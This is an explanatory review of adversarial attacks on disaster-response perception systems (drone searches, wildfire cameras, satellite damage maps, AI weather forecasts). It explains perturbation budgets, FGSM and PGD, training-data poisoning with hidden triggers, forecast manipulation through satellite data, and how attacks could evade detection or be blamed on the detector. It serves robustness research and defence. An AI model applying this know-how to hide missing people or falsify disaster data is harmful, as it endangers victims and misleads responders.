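# Adversarial attacks on disaster-response perception: imperceptible perturbations and physical interference

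## Machine perception in disaster response and how small changes mislead it

Machine perception is software that interprets data from cameras and other sensors, such as a program that marks people in drone photographs or one that grades roof damage in satellite images. Fire services, mountain rescuers and relief organisations use such programs largely because they collect far more imagery than their people can look at. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a system's input that causes the system to make a mistake.

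Research on these attacks developed outside disaster response, mostly using photographs of everyday objects and handwritten digits. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) tried to explain why image classifiers that did very well on ordinary test pictures gave wrong answers, often with high confidence, on altered copies that a person could not tell from the originals. Whether such errors matter to a rescue team depends on how its pictures reach the software and what people do with the answer.

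### Four uses and what an error costs

In 2025, rescuers renewed the search on Monviso, a mountain in the Italian Alps, for a hiker who had been missing for nearly a year. According to Fox News, their drones flew about 50 metres above some 183 hectares and took more than 2,600 photographs. Software processed the photographs in hours and marked objects whose colour and shape did not match the surroundings, including a red helmet. NDTV's *Hiker Missing For Nearly A Year Found After AI Spots His Helmet* reports that rain and fog then delayed the team. Its members got up at 4 a.m. to reach a distant point with a view of the spot, flew a drone there to check the red pixels, and sent photographs and measurements to the coordination centre, which dispatched a helicopter to recover the body.

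A false mark would have required a similar effort from the team, but nobody could have noticed a miss at the time, because nobody would have known which of the 2,600 photographs to open.

That asymmetry comes from how much faster a model can search an image than a person can. Russell Bernal, Cleland-Huang and Scheirer (2024), in *Psych-Occlusion*, asked online participants to find a person in aerial photographs, and estimated from the response times that an operator flying a drone at 30 metres needs 18 seconds to scan 2,500 square metres. A detection model needs less than a tenth of a second. A rescuer in Colorado told Scientific American, in *Drones Are Doing the Dirty, Dangerous Work of Search and Rescue*, that a drone covers almost a square mile an hour in good visibility. At the rates above, one person would need about five hours to scan images of a square mile, and the model would need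 under two minutes. The comparison is rough, because the participants knew that every picture contained somebody and a mountain team may well fly higher.

Russell Bernal and colleagues cite earlier work that found people are still better than machines at searching a given image when the target is small or half hidden behind a tree. They also call recall, the share of real targets that the detector finds, critical in emergency response. The hiker on Monviso was long dead, but a missed detection can be fatal when the person is still alive. Shiner (2026), in *Firefighters use drone to find injured person in woods*, reported such a search in Columbia, Missouri, on 5 October 2026, when firefighters used a drone to find someone who had got lost during a medical emergency and had called for help at 5:16 a.m.

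Cameras on towers and ridges watch for wildfire smoke. The University of California San Diego runs a network of more than 1,000 such cameras, called ALERTCalifornia. Since 2023, the state fire agency, Cal Fire, has used software that scans the network's images and alerts its command centres to possible fires. Staff there check each flagged image and decide whether to send engines. If the software misses a fire, responders lose the early warning and may have to rely on a passer-by to report it. A dispatcher can dismiss a single false alarm in a moment, but frequent false alarms from fog or dust could lead staff to check less carefully.

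Damage mapping is slower, and the people who act on it are further from the scene. In *On the Deployment of Post-Disaster Building Damage Assessment Tools using Satellite Imagery*, Gholami, Robinson and colleagues built a model with the Netherlands Red Cross that compares satellite images from before and after a disaster, outlines the buildings and grades each on a four-step scale from undamaged to destroyed. The Red Cross's 510 initiative was already using an older tool and planned to deploy the new one with a web map. Relief planners use such maps to decide where to send shelters, aid and building material, so missed damage can delay help to people who need it, and falsely reported damage can send supplies to the wrong place.

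Accuracy was modest even without an attacker. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.74 for outlining buildings and 0.6 for grading their damage. Gholami and colleagues argue that automation is valuable in an emergency mainly because it is fast. In *Graph-Attention Network for Spatially-Aware Post-Hurricane Building Damage Assessment from UAV Imagery*, a 2026 paper on drone pictures from the Bahamas after Hurricane Dorian, Hasan, Yeum and colleagues add that damage maps help set the order in which teams search. Their method lets neighbouring buildings influence each other's grades, which might correct a false reading or spread it to nearby buildings.

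Thermal cameras detect the heat that objects give off, so they work in darkness and through a lot of smoke. The Norwegian Red Cross searches for missing people with infrared cameras on drones flown by volunteers, and it took part in almost 1,500 drone searches in 2025, according to Trong-Johansen and Huse (2026), in *Disse bruker drone til å finne deg*. A person may interpret the images without detection software, but an attack on the sensor would still alter what that person sees. A missed detection at night can leave an injured person in the cold until morning, and a false alarm from a deer or a sun-warmed rock sends a ground team over rough terrain in the wrong direction.

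### Where an outsider could reach the input

The sensing chain connects a person on a hillside to a mark on a screen. Light or heat from the scene passes through the optics to the sensor. The camera's electronics turn the reading into an image and compress it, a data link carries the image to a computer, a model scores it, and an operator receives the result. In some systems the model runs on board the drone, before the data link. An outsider could alter the input at four places in this chain.

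| Entry point | What an outsider could alter | What the change then has to survive | Uses with the clearest exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | Clothing, patterns, covers, sources of heat | Distance, angle, weather, optics, image processing, compression | Drone searches, thermal cameras |
| Sensor | Light, heat, ultrasound or radio energy arriving at the device | The camera's own filtering and processing | Drones in flight, fixed smoke cameras |
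| Data link | Pictures on their way to the command post | Little, if the alteration comes after compression | Live drone video, camera networks |
| Uploaded or purchased images | Files, before the responder receives them | Resizing and format conversion | Satellite damage maps, photographs from the public |

A physical attack alters the scene or the energy reaching the sensor, so its effect must persist when the sensor captures the data. A digital attack directly alters the recorded data, either in a file or on the link that transmits it. Digital attacks give the attacker more control. Someone with access to the file can set every pixel to an exact value, but someone who places an object on a hillside, for example, can't be sure that the sensor will record enough of its effect.

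An attacker with digital access to a picture could delete it or substitute last week's, but an operator may notice a missing frame or an empty hillside in the wrong light. An invisible change would avoid this because the picture still looks normal. That helps the attacker only if somebody looks at the picture. In a search like the one on Monviso, where rescuers followed up the marked pictures and software dealt with the rest, a fairly crude alteration to an unmarked picture might also go unnoticed.

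Satellite images take the longest route from camera to user. Gholami and colleagues trained their model on images from the open-data programme of Maxar, a commercial satellite operator. A relief organisation that uses such images did not take them itself, so it has to trust everyone who handled them.

### The perturbation, its budget and the attacker's knowledge

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a model's input, chosen to make the model err, as opposed to random noise or weather. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, give the usual formal statement in their survey of a neighbouring field, self-driving cars. Treat a picture as a long list x of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. The attacker adds a second list δ of the same length and looks for one that changes the model's answer while obeying a limit, most often

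‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The left side is the largest change to any colour value in the picture, and ε is the perturbation budget. With ε = 4/255, no colour value may move by more than four of the 255 steps between black and full brightness, or about 1.6% of the range. Other versions limit the total size of the change instead, and two budgets are comparable only if they measure the same thing. An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must cause a particular one.

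The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), the manual of a widely used testing library, notes that a larger ε makes an error more likely but also makes the attacker's change easier for a person to detect. However, ε measures the change in brightness steps, not how visible it is. The same four-step change may be invisible in foliage but faintly visible against a clear sky.

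The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals fully and can calculate how each input value affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs or behaviour. Yan and Yin distinguish attacks that use the model's confidence scores from attacks that use only its final answer; both require repeated trials on the target. An attacker who can't run such trials can build the perturbation on a different model and rely on transfer, which is when an attack built on one model also works against another.

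Few outsiders could run repeated trials on a rescue team's laptop, so transfer is probably the more realistic route against a private search tool. Some disaster models are much more open. Gholami and colleagues published their code, and the satellite images they trained on, a dataset called xBD, are also public. An outsider could therefore train a model much like the Red Cross one, though its weights might differ. This openness lets other relief organisations use and check the model, but it also means that a safety assessment cannot assume that attackers know nothing about it.

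### Three meanings of "imperceptible"

Authors use "imperceptible" for three different things, and evidence about one of them says little about the others.

A small perturbation is a change to an image, limited so tightly that a person comparing the original and altered versions on a screen sees little or no difference. Most of the laboratory literature uses the term in this sense, and most of its experiments are digital attacks.

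An inconspicuous object is a visible item, such as a patterned umbrella, that bystanders do not find suspicious. It can greatly change the pixels in a limited area of the image, so a low per-pixel budget does not describe it. Whether it goes unnoticed depends on the setting. An adversarial patch, a visible printed or thermal pattern optimised to mislead a model whenever it appears in view, might go unnoticed on a jacket at a festival but look very odd on an empty moor.

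A signal outside human senses is infrared light, heat, ultrasound or radio energy that a sensor registers but a person does not. People at the scene notice nothing, but the recorded image may show an obvious mark. An operator viewing the image could notice what a bystander next to the camera could not. With an inconspicuous object, the bystander may be the one who notices it.

### Why tiny changes add up

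The simplest model that can go wrong in this way is a weighted sum. Suppose that a program decides whether a picture contains a person by calculating a score

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

where the x's are the colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, the w's are weights fixed in training and b is a constant. A high score means "person". A perturbation δ changes the score by w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ. An attacker who wants to lower it as far as the budget allows takes every value with a positive weight down by ε and every value with a negative weight up by ε. All the contributions then point the same way. If m is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign, the total shift is

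ε × m × n.

Goodfellow and colleagues derived this expression. Its important term is n, the number of changes, which grows with the size of the picture while the limit on each change stays the same.

A common input size for image classifiers is 224 × 224 pixels with three colours, so n = 150,528. If the average weight is 0.001 and ε is 4/255, changing one colour value can move the score by only about 0.000016, but changing all of them together can move it by 4/255 × 0.001 × 150,528, or about 2.36.

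Random changes of the same size have much less effect. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift is ε × m × √n, or about 0.006 for weights of equal size. The aligned perturbation produces a shift about 388 times as large without changing any pixel by more.

If the program converts the score to a probability with the standard logistic function, a picture with a score of 1.5 gets an 82% probability of containing a person. The aligned perturbation lowers the score to −0.86 and the probability to 30%, so a program that reports anything above 50% would no longer report the person. The random changes would typically alter the probability by about a tenth of a percentage point.

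A real weighted-sum model behaves as the formula predicts. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of perturbed ones. The perturbation altered pixel values by up to 0.25, about sixteen times 4/255, which was easily visible but left the digits readable. These images have only 784 values, so each has to change more. On a full-colour photograph, the researchers changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a deep network, with alterations the size of the smallest brightness difference that an ordinary image file records.

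A network trained on pictures with random noise still got 86.2% of the perturbed digits wrong, against 89.4% for a network without that training. Coping well with sensor noise is therefore little evidence that a smoke detector or search tool can handle deliberate changes.

The formula also shows why an attacker can make large changes to a small patch instead of tiny changes to the whole picture. A square of 28 × 28 pixels covers one sixty-fourth of the picture and holds 2,352 colour values. If each value could move across the whole brightness range, the square alone would shift the score by about 2.35, practically the same as a change of four steps everywhere. This figure is an upper limit, because real pixels usually have less room to move.

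### Where the linear account stops

The argument shows that a weighted sum can fail under tiny aligned changes, but not that every large model must. The score of the unaltered picture is also a sum over n values, so it may grow with n too, and training on larger pictures may produce smaller weights. The average weight of 0.001 is an assumption, and the result is proportional to it.

Deep networks, which handle most of the perception in the deployments above, are linear only locally and approximately. Many divide the space of possible inputs into regions. Within each region the score is an exact weighted sum of the input values, but the weights change from one region to the next. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such networks are still linear enough for small changes to mislead them, since engineers design them that way to make training easier. Their fast gradient sign method treats the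 network as a weighted sum near the given image, checks whether raising each input value would increase the model's error, and shifts every value by ε in the direction that increases it.

By 2016 this explanation was generally accepted, according to *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), which proposed a different one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the accepted explanation directly by tracing the network's linear pieces along the path from ordinary pictures to their adversarial versions. The path crosses many pieces, typically more than a path in a random direction does, so the strict claim that the network is one weighted sum over the whole distance is false. The method still works, and stronger attacks allow for the boundaries between pieces by taking small steps and recalculating the direction after each one.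 The weighted sum helps explain why alignment matters, but it is a poor guide to how far a particular network's score will move.

The main rival explanation attributes adversarial examples to the data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that images contain patterns that predict the correct label well but that people don't use. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it stays partly correlated after the worst change within the budget. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness. A model therefore relies on faint, brittle patterns as well as visible features such as ears and tails, and an attacker can reverse the faint patterns without changing anything a person would look at.

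In their central experiment, they gave each ordinary picture a small perturbation that made a standard model assign it to another class. They then relabelled the pictures with those classes and trained a new model on them. To a person, the whole training set looked mislabelled, with dogs marked as cats. Yet the new model got 63.3% right on untouched, correctly labelled pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten classes. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%.

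Traces of the ordinary, visible features may have leaked into the new labels, and the researchers acknowledge a small effect of this kind. In a second version, they chose the wrong label by a fixed rule, so that the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The model still reached 43.7% accuracy, which is hard to explain unless the perturbations carried real information about the classes.

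Ilyas and colleagues do not claim to have explained every case, and they cite another researcher's perturbations, which mislead a model without using such features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes the broader interpretation. The linear and feature accounts are also less opposed than they seem, since a model could combine thousands of brittle patterns in something close to a weighted sum.

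The feature account explains why an attack built on one model tends to work on another, since models trained on similar pictures learn similar brittle patterns. In the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, attacks transferred most often to the network designs that learned best from the relabelled pictures. Keeping a damage-mapping model secret would therefore protect it less than responders might hope if its training images are public. The account also suggests that adding more satellite pictures of the same kind would not fix the weakness, because the brittle patterns improve accuracy on ordinary pictures and normal training would keep reinforcing them.

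## Digital experiments on disaster imagery and sensor data

If the linear and feature accounts are right, software trained on disaster imagery should be as easy to mislead as software trained on everyday photographs. Several groups have tested this by altering image files and weather data on a computer. This gives them control over every value, and the changes don't have to survive being photographed, or printed as they do in later experiments.

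### Projected gradient descent

The fast gradient sign method calculates the direction of its perturbation only once, at the original image, and that direction may be wrong further from the image. *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, a 2026 paper on how researchers run adversarial tests, notes that single-step attacks underestimated how vulnerable models are.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) made a standard test, takes smaller steps and works out the direction again after each one. A step is

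xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ, y))).

Here xₜ is the picture after t steps, y is its correct label and J is the model's error on that label. The gradient ∇J gives the change in error for a slight rise in each colour value. The sign function keeps only the direction, up or down, and α is the step size. The projection Π then moves any value more than ε from the original back to that limit.

Suppose a pixel starts at 100 on a scale of 0 to 255, and the attack can change it by at most 8, in steps of 3. If brightening the pixel keeps raising the error, the value goes to 103, then 106, then 109, which the projection cuts to 108. If the gradient changes sign after the second step, the third step lowers the value to 103, a correction that a single-step attack can't make.

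Testers often run PGD from several random starting points within the budget. The 2017 paper used 100,000 starting points per picture in one experiment and found that the runs ended at similar levels of error. It concluded that PGD is nearly as strong as any attack that relies on gradients can be. Because the evidence is experimental, a stronger attack may still exist, so a model's accuracy under PGD is an upper limit on its accuracy under the worst change within the budget.

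### An aerial disaster classifier

Kose and Zhou (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Aerial Disaster Recognition*, used PGD to attack a classifier that sorts aerial images into earthquake damage, flood, fire and normal scenes. The classifier was a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, pretrained on everyday photographs. They took 1,000 images per class from AIDERV2, a public collection of drone and satellite images, and held out 400 of the 4,000 for testing. The model classified 93.25% of the unaltered test images correctly.

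Kose and Zhou tested a white-box attack with 45 combinations of perturbation budget, step size and number of steps. They ran it first on the original model and then on versions they had retrained with adversarial images as half of the training data.

| Budget ε | Accuracy after ordinary training | Accuracy after retraining on attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93.25% | 91.00% |
| 4/255 | 27.75–31.25% | 78.2–87.2% |
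| 8/255 | 25.25–31.00% | 76.5–86.5% |
| 16/255 | 21.00–31.00% | 75.0–85.1% |

With a perturbation of 4/255, the example flood image looks the same as the original. At 16/255 it still looks natural at a glance, but a careful viewer can see fine grain.

Even the smallest budget was larger than necessary. In the weakest setting, ten steps of 0.001 could change a colour value by at most 0.01 of the brightness range, or about 2.6/255, yet accuracy still fell to 31%. Accuracy in that setting was the same under all three budgets, which is consistent with the attack never reaching any of them. Going up to 16/255 lowered the program's accuracy by at most another ten points.

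An attack that found an error for every picture would bring accuracy to zero, and guessing would give about 25%. The lowest accuracy was 21%, which suggests that the attack could have been stronger. Some settings were poorly chosen. For example, a step of 0.020 is larger than the whole budget of 4/255 (about 0.016), which leaves little room for fine corrections, and accuracy was slightly higher there than with smaller steps. The program may therefore be more vulnerable than the table shows.

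Sampling error on the 400 test pictures is only about four percentage points at these accuracies, which is too small to explain a fall of more than 60 but could account for many of the differences between settings. It matters more that the 100 pictures per class, all from one collection, are a small sample of the floods and fires a drone might encounter. The tables also give only overall accuracy under attack, not how many floods the program classified as "normal". Responders would want that number, since a flood misclassified as an earthquake would at least lead somebody to look at the picture.

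The retrained versions stayed at or above 75% in every setting and lost about two points on unaltered images. This technique, adversarial training, has been studied for longer outside disaster imagery. Kose and Zhou used PGD both to train and to test the versions and left transfer and black-box attacks to future work, so their result shows resistance to only one family of attacks.

In a single run on 400 test pictures, every accuracy must be a multiple of 0.25%. All the figures for the original model are, but several for the retrained models, such as 85.1% and 83.4%, are not. These could be averages over several runs, although the paper doesn't describe any. The paper also reports 30 retrained models, but its settings would produce 45. The fall in accuracy under attack is therefore better supported than the defence results.

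### Smoke detectors, noise and pasted clouds

PGD needs access to the model's internals. Ide and Yang (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness for Deep Learning-Based Wildfire Prediction Models*, wanted a test that would work on any smoke detector, so their Wildfire Adversarial Robustness Procedure (WARP) uses random noise and pasted pictures of clouds. Despite its name, WARP does not search for the most harmful change. It measures how well a detector copes with accidental disturbances, and an attacker who optimised the change could presumably do more damage.

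Researchers trained two detectors and tested them on 1,661 fixed-camera images, all containing smoke. YOLOv8n is a small convolutional network, which builds its answer from local patterns. RT-DETR-l is a transformer, which relates distant parts of the image to one another. Detectors were scored by mean average precision, which is higher when they find the smoke, place the box accurately and avoid false alarms. Out of 100, YOLOv8n began at 39.0 and RT-DETR-l at 32.2.

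The noise test replaces each picture x with

x′ = (1 − a)x + aσr,

where r is random noise, σ is the spread of values in that picture and a is the noise level. At a = 0.21, YOLOv8n lost 50.8% of its score and RT-DETR-l lost 86.5%. The two also failed differently: YOLOv8n became cautious and sometimes reported nothing, while RT-DETR-l began to mark clear sky as smoke.

Ide and Yang describe the noise at this level as barely visible, with the picture seeming only a little dimmer. But the factor (1 − a) alone takes a bright pixel from 200 to 158, a drop of 42 brightness steps, while the largest budget in the AIDERV2 study was 16. People adjust to a dimmer picture without thinking about it, so they can miss a change that exceeds any budget laboratories normally use. The test also can't separate the effect of the noise from that of the dimming.

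In the cloud test, a cloud 25 pixels wide was pasted into 625 positions in every picture, for over a million placements in total. YOLOv8n drew a box around the pasted cloud in 32 of them and RT-DETR-l in 98. A small, ordinary cloud by itself is very rarely mistaken for smoke, although most errors were in the middle band of the picture, where real smoke usually appears.

The paper also reports "flip" rates of about 50% for YOLOv8n and 34% for RT-DETR-l, and discusses them as smoke detections that the cloud overturned. Under its formulas, however, a flip is the opposite change, from missed smoke to detected smoke. The reported rates also don't match the formulas. YOLOv8n missed the smoke in only 165 of the 1,661 pictures, so its rate averaged over all of them could not exceed 10%. These rates are best left out of safety assessments until someone recalculates them.

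### Extra colour bands and poisoned training data

Many satellites record near-infrared light as well as visible colours. The extra band might make a model harder to mislead, because a false pattern would have to look right in both visible and near-infrared light, or it might give an attacker more values to alter. In *Quantifying the robustness of deep multispectral segmentation models against natural perturbations*, Bishoff, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) compared four models using 27,021 overhead image tiles from three American cities. The models labelled each pixel as ground, foliage, building, water or elevated road. One used visible colour, one used near-infrared, and two combined them at different stages.

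The experiments tested data poisoning, not small perturbations. In data poisoning, an attacker plants altered examples in a model's training data. The attacker alters the picture that a responder later submits only to add a trigger that the model has learned to react to.

In two of the attacks, the researchers added a black line or square to 10% of the training pictures and relabelled the foliage in them as buildings. When the same mark appeared in a test picture, the models labelled 92% to 94% of the foliage pixels as buildings. In a third attack, the researchers left the labels unchanged and covered the buildings in some training pictures with a picture of foliage, like a roof garden. The models then labelled 89% to 91% of that foliage's pixels as buildings wherever it appeared. On ordinary pictures, all the poisoned models scored at least as well as the clean ones, so a relief organisation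 that downloaded one and checked it on normal images would find nothing wrong.

The extra band gave no protection. It is safer to say that it made no clear difference than to conclude, as Bishoff and colleagues do, that it makes models less robust to attack. The attack success rates for the four models differ by about two percentage points at most, and the paper reports no repeat runs of the poisoning.

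Near-infrared did help against simulated weather. On a scale where 1 means predicted and true areas match exactly, the visible-colour model fell from 0.76 to 0.46 in snow and 0.47 in haze. The model that combined the bands at the input fell from 0.77 to 0.65 in snow and 0.61 in haze. Some of that advantage comes from the simulation, which put less snow and haze into the near-infrared band because they affect it less in reality. An agency that buys a near-infrared sensor for bad weather may still get no protection against attacks.

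### Inventing and hiding extreme weather

Emergency managers base evacuation decisions partly on weather forecasts, and forecasting centres are preparing to use AI models alongside physics-based simulations. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) describes an attack on GenCast, a forecasting model from Google. GenCast uses two snapshots of the global atmosphere, taken twelve hours apart, to predict the next one, then uses that prediction to forecast further ahead. At the resolution used in the paper, each snapshot has 65,160 grid points and more than five million values for quantities such as wind, temperature and pressure.

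Forecasting centres estimate those values at each grid point by combining an earlier forecast with readings from satellites, balloons, aircraft, ships and ground stations, a process called data assimilation. Satellites supply about 90% of the data. Imgrund and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls one of roughly a hundred satellites. A satellite in polar orbit scans the whole Earth about every twelve hours, so its operator could change values almost everywhere, but only slightly, because other sources cover the same places.

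The researchers capped the standard deviation of the added noise at 0.25% of the small disagreement that always exists between the forecast and the final snapshot. They consider this limit cautious because an average satellite accounts for over 1% of the total observation error. In the experiments, the attack adds tiny amounts of noise across the whole grid, although the paper's abstract mentions changing less than 0.1% of the measurements, which could suggest that only a few readings are altered.

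Like PGD, the method calculates a gradient, takes a step, and projects the result back into the budget. GenCast produces each snapshot by refining random noise in 40 stages, so calculating the full gradient would require too much computation. Imgrund and colleagues instead approximated the process with two stages and repeated the attack step 50 times.

To produce false forecasts of extreme weather, the researchers picked 100 large towns and cities and random dates in 2022, then altered the data from two days earlier. A false forecast counted as extreme if it passed a threshold based on the 99th percentile of past yearly extremes. On average, reaching the threshold took noise of about 0.08% for wind and temperature, and less than 0.05% for rain. At the full 0.25%, the attack raised the forecast wind by an average of 111 km/h over twelve hours, the temperature by 24.6°C and the twelve-hour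 rainfall by 221 mm.

The researchers also tried to hide three real disasters, using data from two and a half days before each peak. The altered forecast for Cyclone Amphan, which struck South Asia in 2020, showed the storm dropping its rain over the sea and weakening before landfall. The forecast track of Hurricane Katrina moved away from New Orleans. The European heat wave of 2006 also disappeared from the forecast, but the altered temperatures around the North Sea were 5°C to 10°C, which a meteorologist would probably question. The researchers suggest that an attacker could aim for a more believable temperature, but they did not test this.

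A statistical test for excess noise would have caught about 3% of the attacks on wind and temperature and 0.2% of those on rain, even if the defender knew the normal noise level exactly. Imgrund and colleagues conclude that statistical detection is not a viable defence, but their test measures only the total amount of noise. A perturbation aimed at one city may have a spatial pattern that measurement error lacks, and they did not test a detector for such patterns.

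The largest gap between this experiment and a real attack is data assimilation. The researchers changed the finished grid, but a satellite operator controls only raw readings, and assimilation might weaken or distort a planned change. The attacker would also have to continue the attack as new forecasts replaced old ones. White-box access is often an unrealistic assumption, but it is plausible here because developers publish many leading weather models. Without it, an attacker who needed 1,000 trials on a system that forecasts every twelve hours would need about 500 days.

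Forecasting centres could partly guard against these attacks by running a physics-based model whenever the AI model predicts extreme weather. This might expose a false hurricane that an attack had added to the forecast, though the two models' forecasts sometimes differ even without an attack. The check would miss an attack that removed a real hurricane, because the AI forecast would give the centre no reason to run the second model.

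### Vision-language models

Researchers also study attacks on vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. Several papers from 2026 deal with models that read satellite and aerial images. *GeoThreat* (2026) covers targeted attacks that transfer from one such model to another. *AirflowAttack* (2026) covers similar attacks on infrared images, using perturbations that imitate warm air, and *From Clouds to Hallucinations* (2026) covers systems that retrieve reference material before they answer. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls PGD the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

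The 21% from AIDERV2 does not apply to vision-language models. Any wrong label counted as a success against the ResNet-50, but hiding a collapsed bridge from a relief planner requires an answer that omits the bridge and still sounds plausible, which is harder to achieve. However, many vision-language models reuse publicly available image encoders, so an attacker could develop a perturbation on the public encoder that might transfer to the full model. Only tests on disaster images, scored by whether the answer would have changed a decision, can show which of these factors matters more.

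### What darkness does without an attacker

Disaster conditions can make a detector miss people even without an attacker. Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) measured this effect in *AegisBench*, an unreviewed preprint with public code and results. They applied nine simulated conditions, each at three levels of severity, to two sets of aerial search images and ran three detectors of different designs on them. They fixed each detector's reporting threshold beforehand on clear images, as a rescue team would have to. The table shows the share of people the detectors found under some of the conditions at their most severe.

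| Condition | HERIDAL: wilderness from high altitude | SARD: staged rescues from lower altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 74.5–79.2% | 87.9–89.1% |
| Glare on water | 61.4–68.2% | 62.9–66.6% |
| Smoke | 14.8–40.7% | 30.3–39.1% |
| Dust | 7.1–10.4% | 5.0–16.0% |
| Rain | 0.3–5.6% | 77.8–85.5% |
| Low light | 0% | 0% |

The difference in rain is probably an artefact, because the simulated streaks grow with image size, and HERIDAL images are much larger while the people in them are not.

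The zeros for low light are harder to dismiss. The most severe level leaves 4.5% of the light, which Vinaykumar and Kamasani compare to dim dusk, and adds the graininess of a dark photograph. Lowering the reporting threshold would not have helped, because a score covering all thresholds also fell almost to zero. The researchers then ran one detector on 300 real night pictures from drones, and it found 2 of 759 people. Those pictures show city streets, which the detector had not been trained on, and without matching daytime pictures nobody can tell how much of the failure was due to darkness. After they retrained the detector on milder simulated darkness, it found 19% of the people in the most severe simulation, but only 4 of the 759 in the real pictures.

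This result is worse than any from the PGD attacks on the AIDERV2 classifier, and it required no knowledge of the model. There is a strong case for fixing night performance first. However, the crew knows when it is dark, a light meter on the drone can confirm it, and a thermal camera may still work. A small perturbation could occur in clear daylight, when the crew has the most reason to trust the software.

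### Why a silent miss hides an attack

When the detectors in *AegisBench* failed, they mostly stopped marking people, while the boxes that remained usually stayed in the right place. Missed people are harder for an operator to notice than misplaced boxes, because a frame with no boxes looks the same whether the hillside is empty or the detector has missed somebody. Glare on water caused more obvious errors. On SARD, it raised one detector's false alarms from 33 to 655, which an operator would soon notice.

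An attacker who wants a person to stay lost benefits when the detector fails without any obvious sign. Even in clear conditions, the detectors missed between one person in nine and one in four, so a search team that later learns its software missed somebody has little reason to suspect tampering. An unusual miss rate might reveal an attack, but the team cannot measure that rate without knowing where people actually were, which is what the drone search is meant to establish. The team could place volunteers or dummies at known spots and check whether the software marks them. That would reveal a general failure, but not an attack on a single picture.

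### Deleting the data instead

Someone who can alter a picture could instead delete it, which requires no gradients or knowledge of the model. The usual argument for altering it is that a missing picture may lead the team to fly the area again, whereas the operator still trusts subtly altered footage, and the area is recorded as searched.

The reply holds for deletion, but an attacker has other crude options. A person in a drone photograph may be only a few dozen pixels across. Ordinary photo editing could cover those pixels with the surrounding grass, which would mislead both the software and anyone who opened the picture. A small perturbation leaves the person visible to a human reviewer, so for an attacker with full control of a search team's files, it is often both less effective and more difficult. Its main advantage comes later, when an investigator finds the missing person in an apparently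 genuine picture and blames the detector.

Subtlety matters more when the attacker controls only part of the data. If one weather satellite stopped reporting, a forecasting centre would still have the other ninety-nine or so, and the forecast would probably change little. Deleting the data also could not have moved Katrina's forecast landfall to a place the attacker chose. If the satellite instead sent wildly false readings, quality checks would probably reject them. Imgrund and colleagues therefore designed their attack to keep its changes within normal error.

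A digital signature added inside the camera would expose a painted-over hiker and a small perturbation equally well, if the tampering happened after the camera signed the file. Signing would not help against a satellite operator who falsifies the readings before signing them.

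## Whether small perturbations survive printing and re-photographing

Kose and Zhou attacked aerial pictures with PGD by altering the stored files. A faint pattern on a printed object works only if enough of its fine detail survives both printing and re-photographing.

### What the printer, air and camera do to a pattern

A laser printer with black toner imitates grey by scattering black dots that look grey from a distance, a technique called dithering. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, printed and scanned images of the ovals that American voters fill in on ballots, and the scans came out darker and noisier than the originals. Classifiers that were over 99% accurate on the digital ovals fell below 90% on unaltered printed ones until the researchers added a program that removes printing noise.

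Colour printers also introduce errors. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) printed three patterns on a professional printer costing about $35,000 and used three cameras to compare the prints with their digital originals. On average, 99.34% of the pixels differed. That figure includes pixels that differed by only one brightness step, but the largest difference in each comparison averaged 221 steps out of 255. A slight misalignment at a sharp edge could explain some of the largest differences.

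Between the print and the camera, haze reduces contrast. The lens spreads each point of light over neighbouring pixels, and a moving drone blurs the image further. The sensor then adds random noise. When Biton and colleagues photographed an unchanging indoor scene every 30 seconds, 78% of the pixels changed from one picture to the next. Most colour cameras measure only one colour at each pixel and estimate the other two from its neighbours. Software may then resize and compress the picture. JPEG compression works on blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and mostly discards fine detail that people hardly notice, and small perturbations tend to be in that detail.

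Some of these steps damage the perturbation more than others. Brighter light adds about the same amount to the altered and unaltered scenes, so the difference between them, δ, stays about the same. Cutting the contrast by a fifth shrinks δ by a fifth but preserves its pattern. Blur does more damage because it averages neighbouring pixels. If the attacker makes one pixel four levels brighter and the next four levels darker, averaging them cancels both changes.

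In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested which image changes undo an attack by applying each one separately to image files whose pixels had been altered by up to 16/255 of their range. Changes in brightness and contrast undid less than 5% of the successful attacks by two simple methods and less than 20% of those by a more refined one. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid as many as 80% to 90% of the attacks that had used repeated steps. An attack would therefore be more likely to survive a change in lighting than a slightly out-of-focus lens.

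### The argument over moving cameras

Kurakin and colleagues also tested small perturbations using a printer and camera. They printed photographs of everyday objects, photographed the pages with a phone, and ran the cropped pictures through the classifier they had built the attacks against. They used ordinary indoor light and pointed the phone roughly straight at the page. They compared the fast gradient sign method, a version that takes repeated small steps, and a version that pushes each picture towards the label the model considers least likely.

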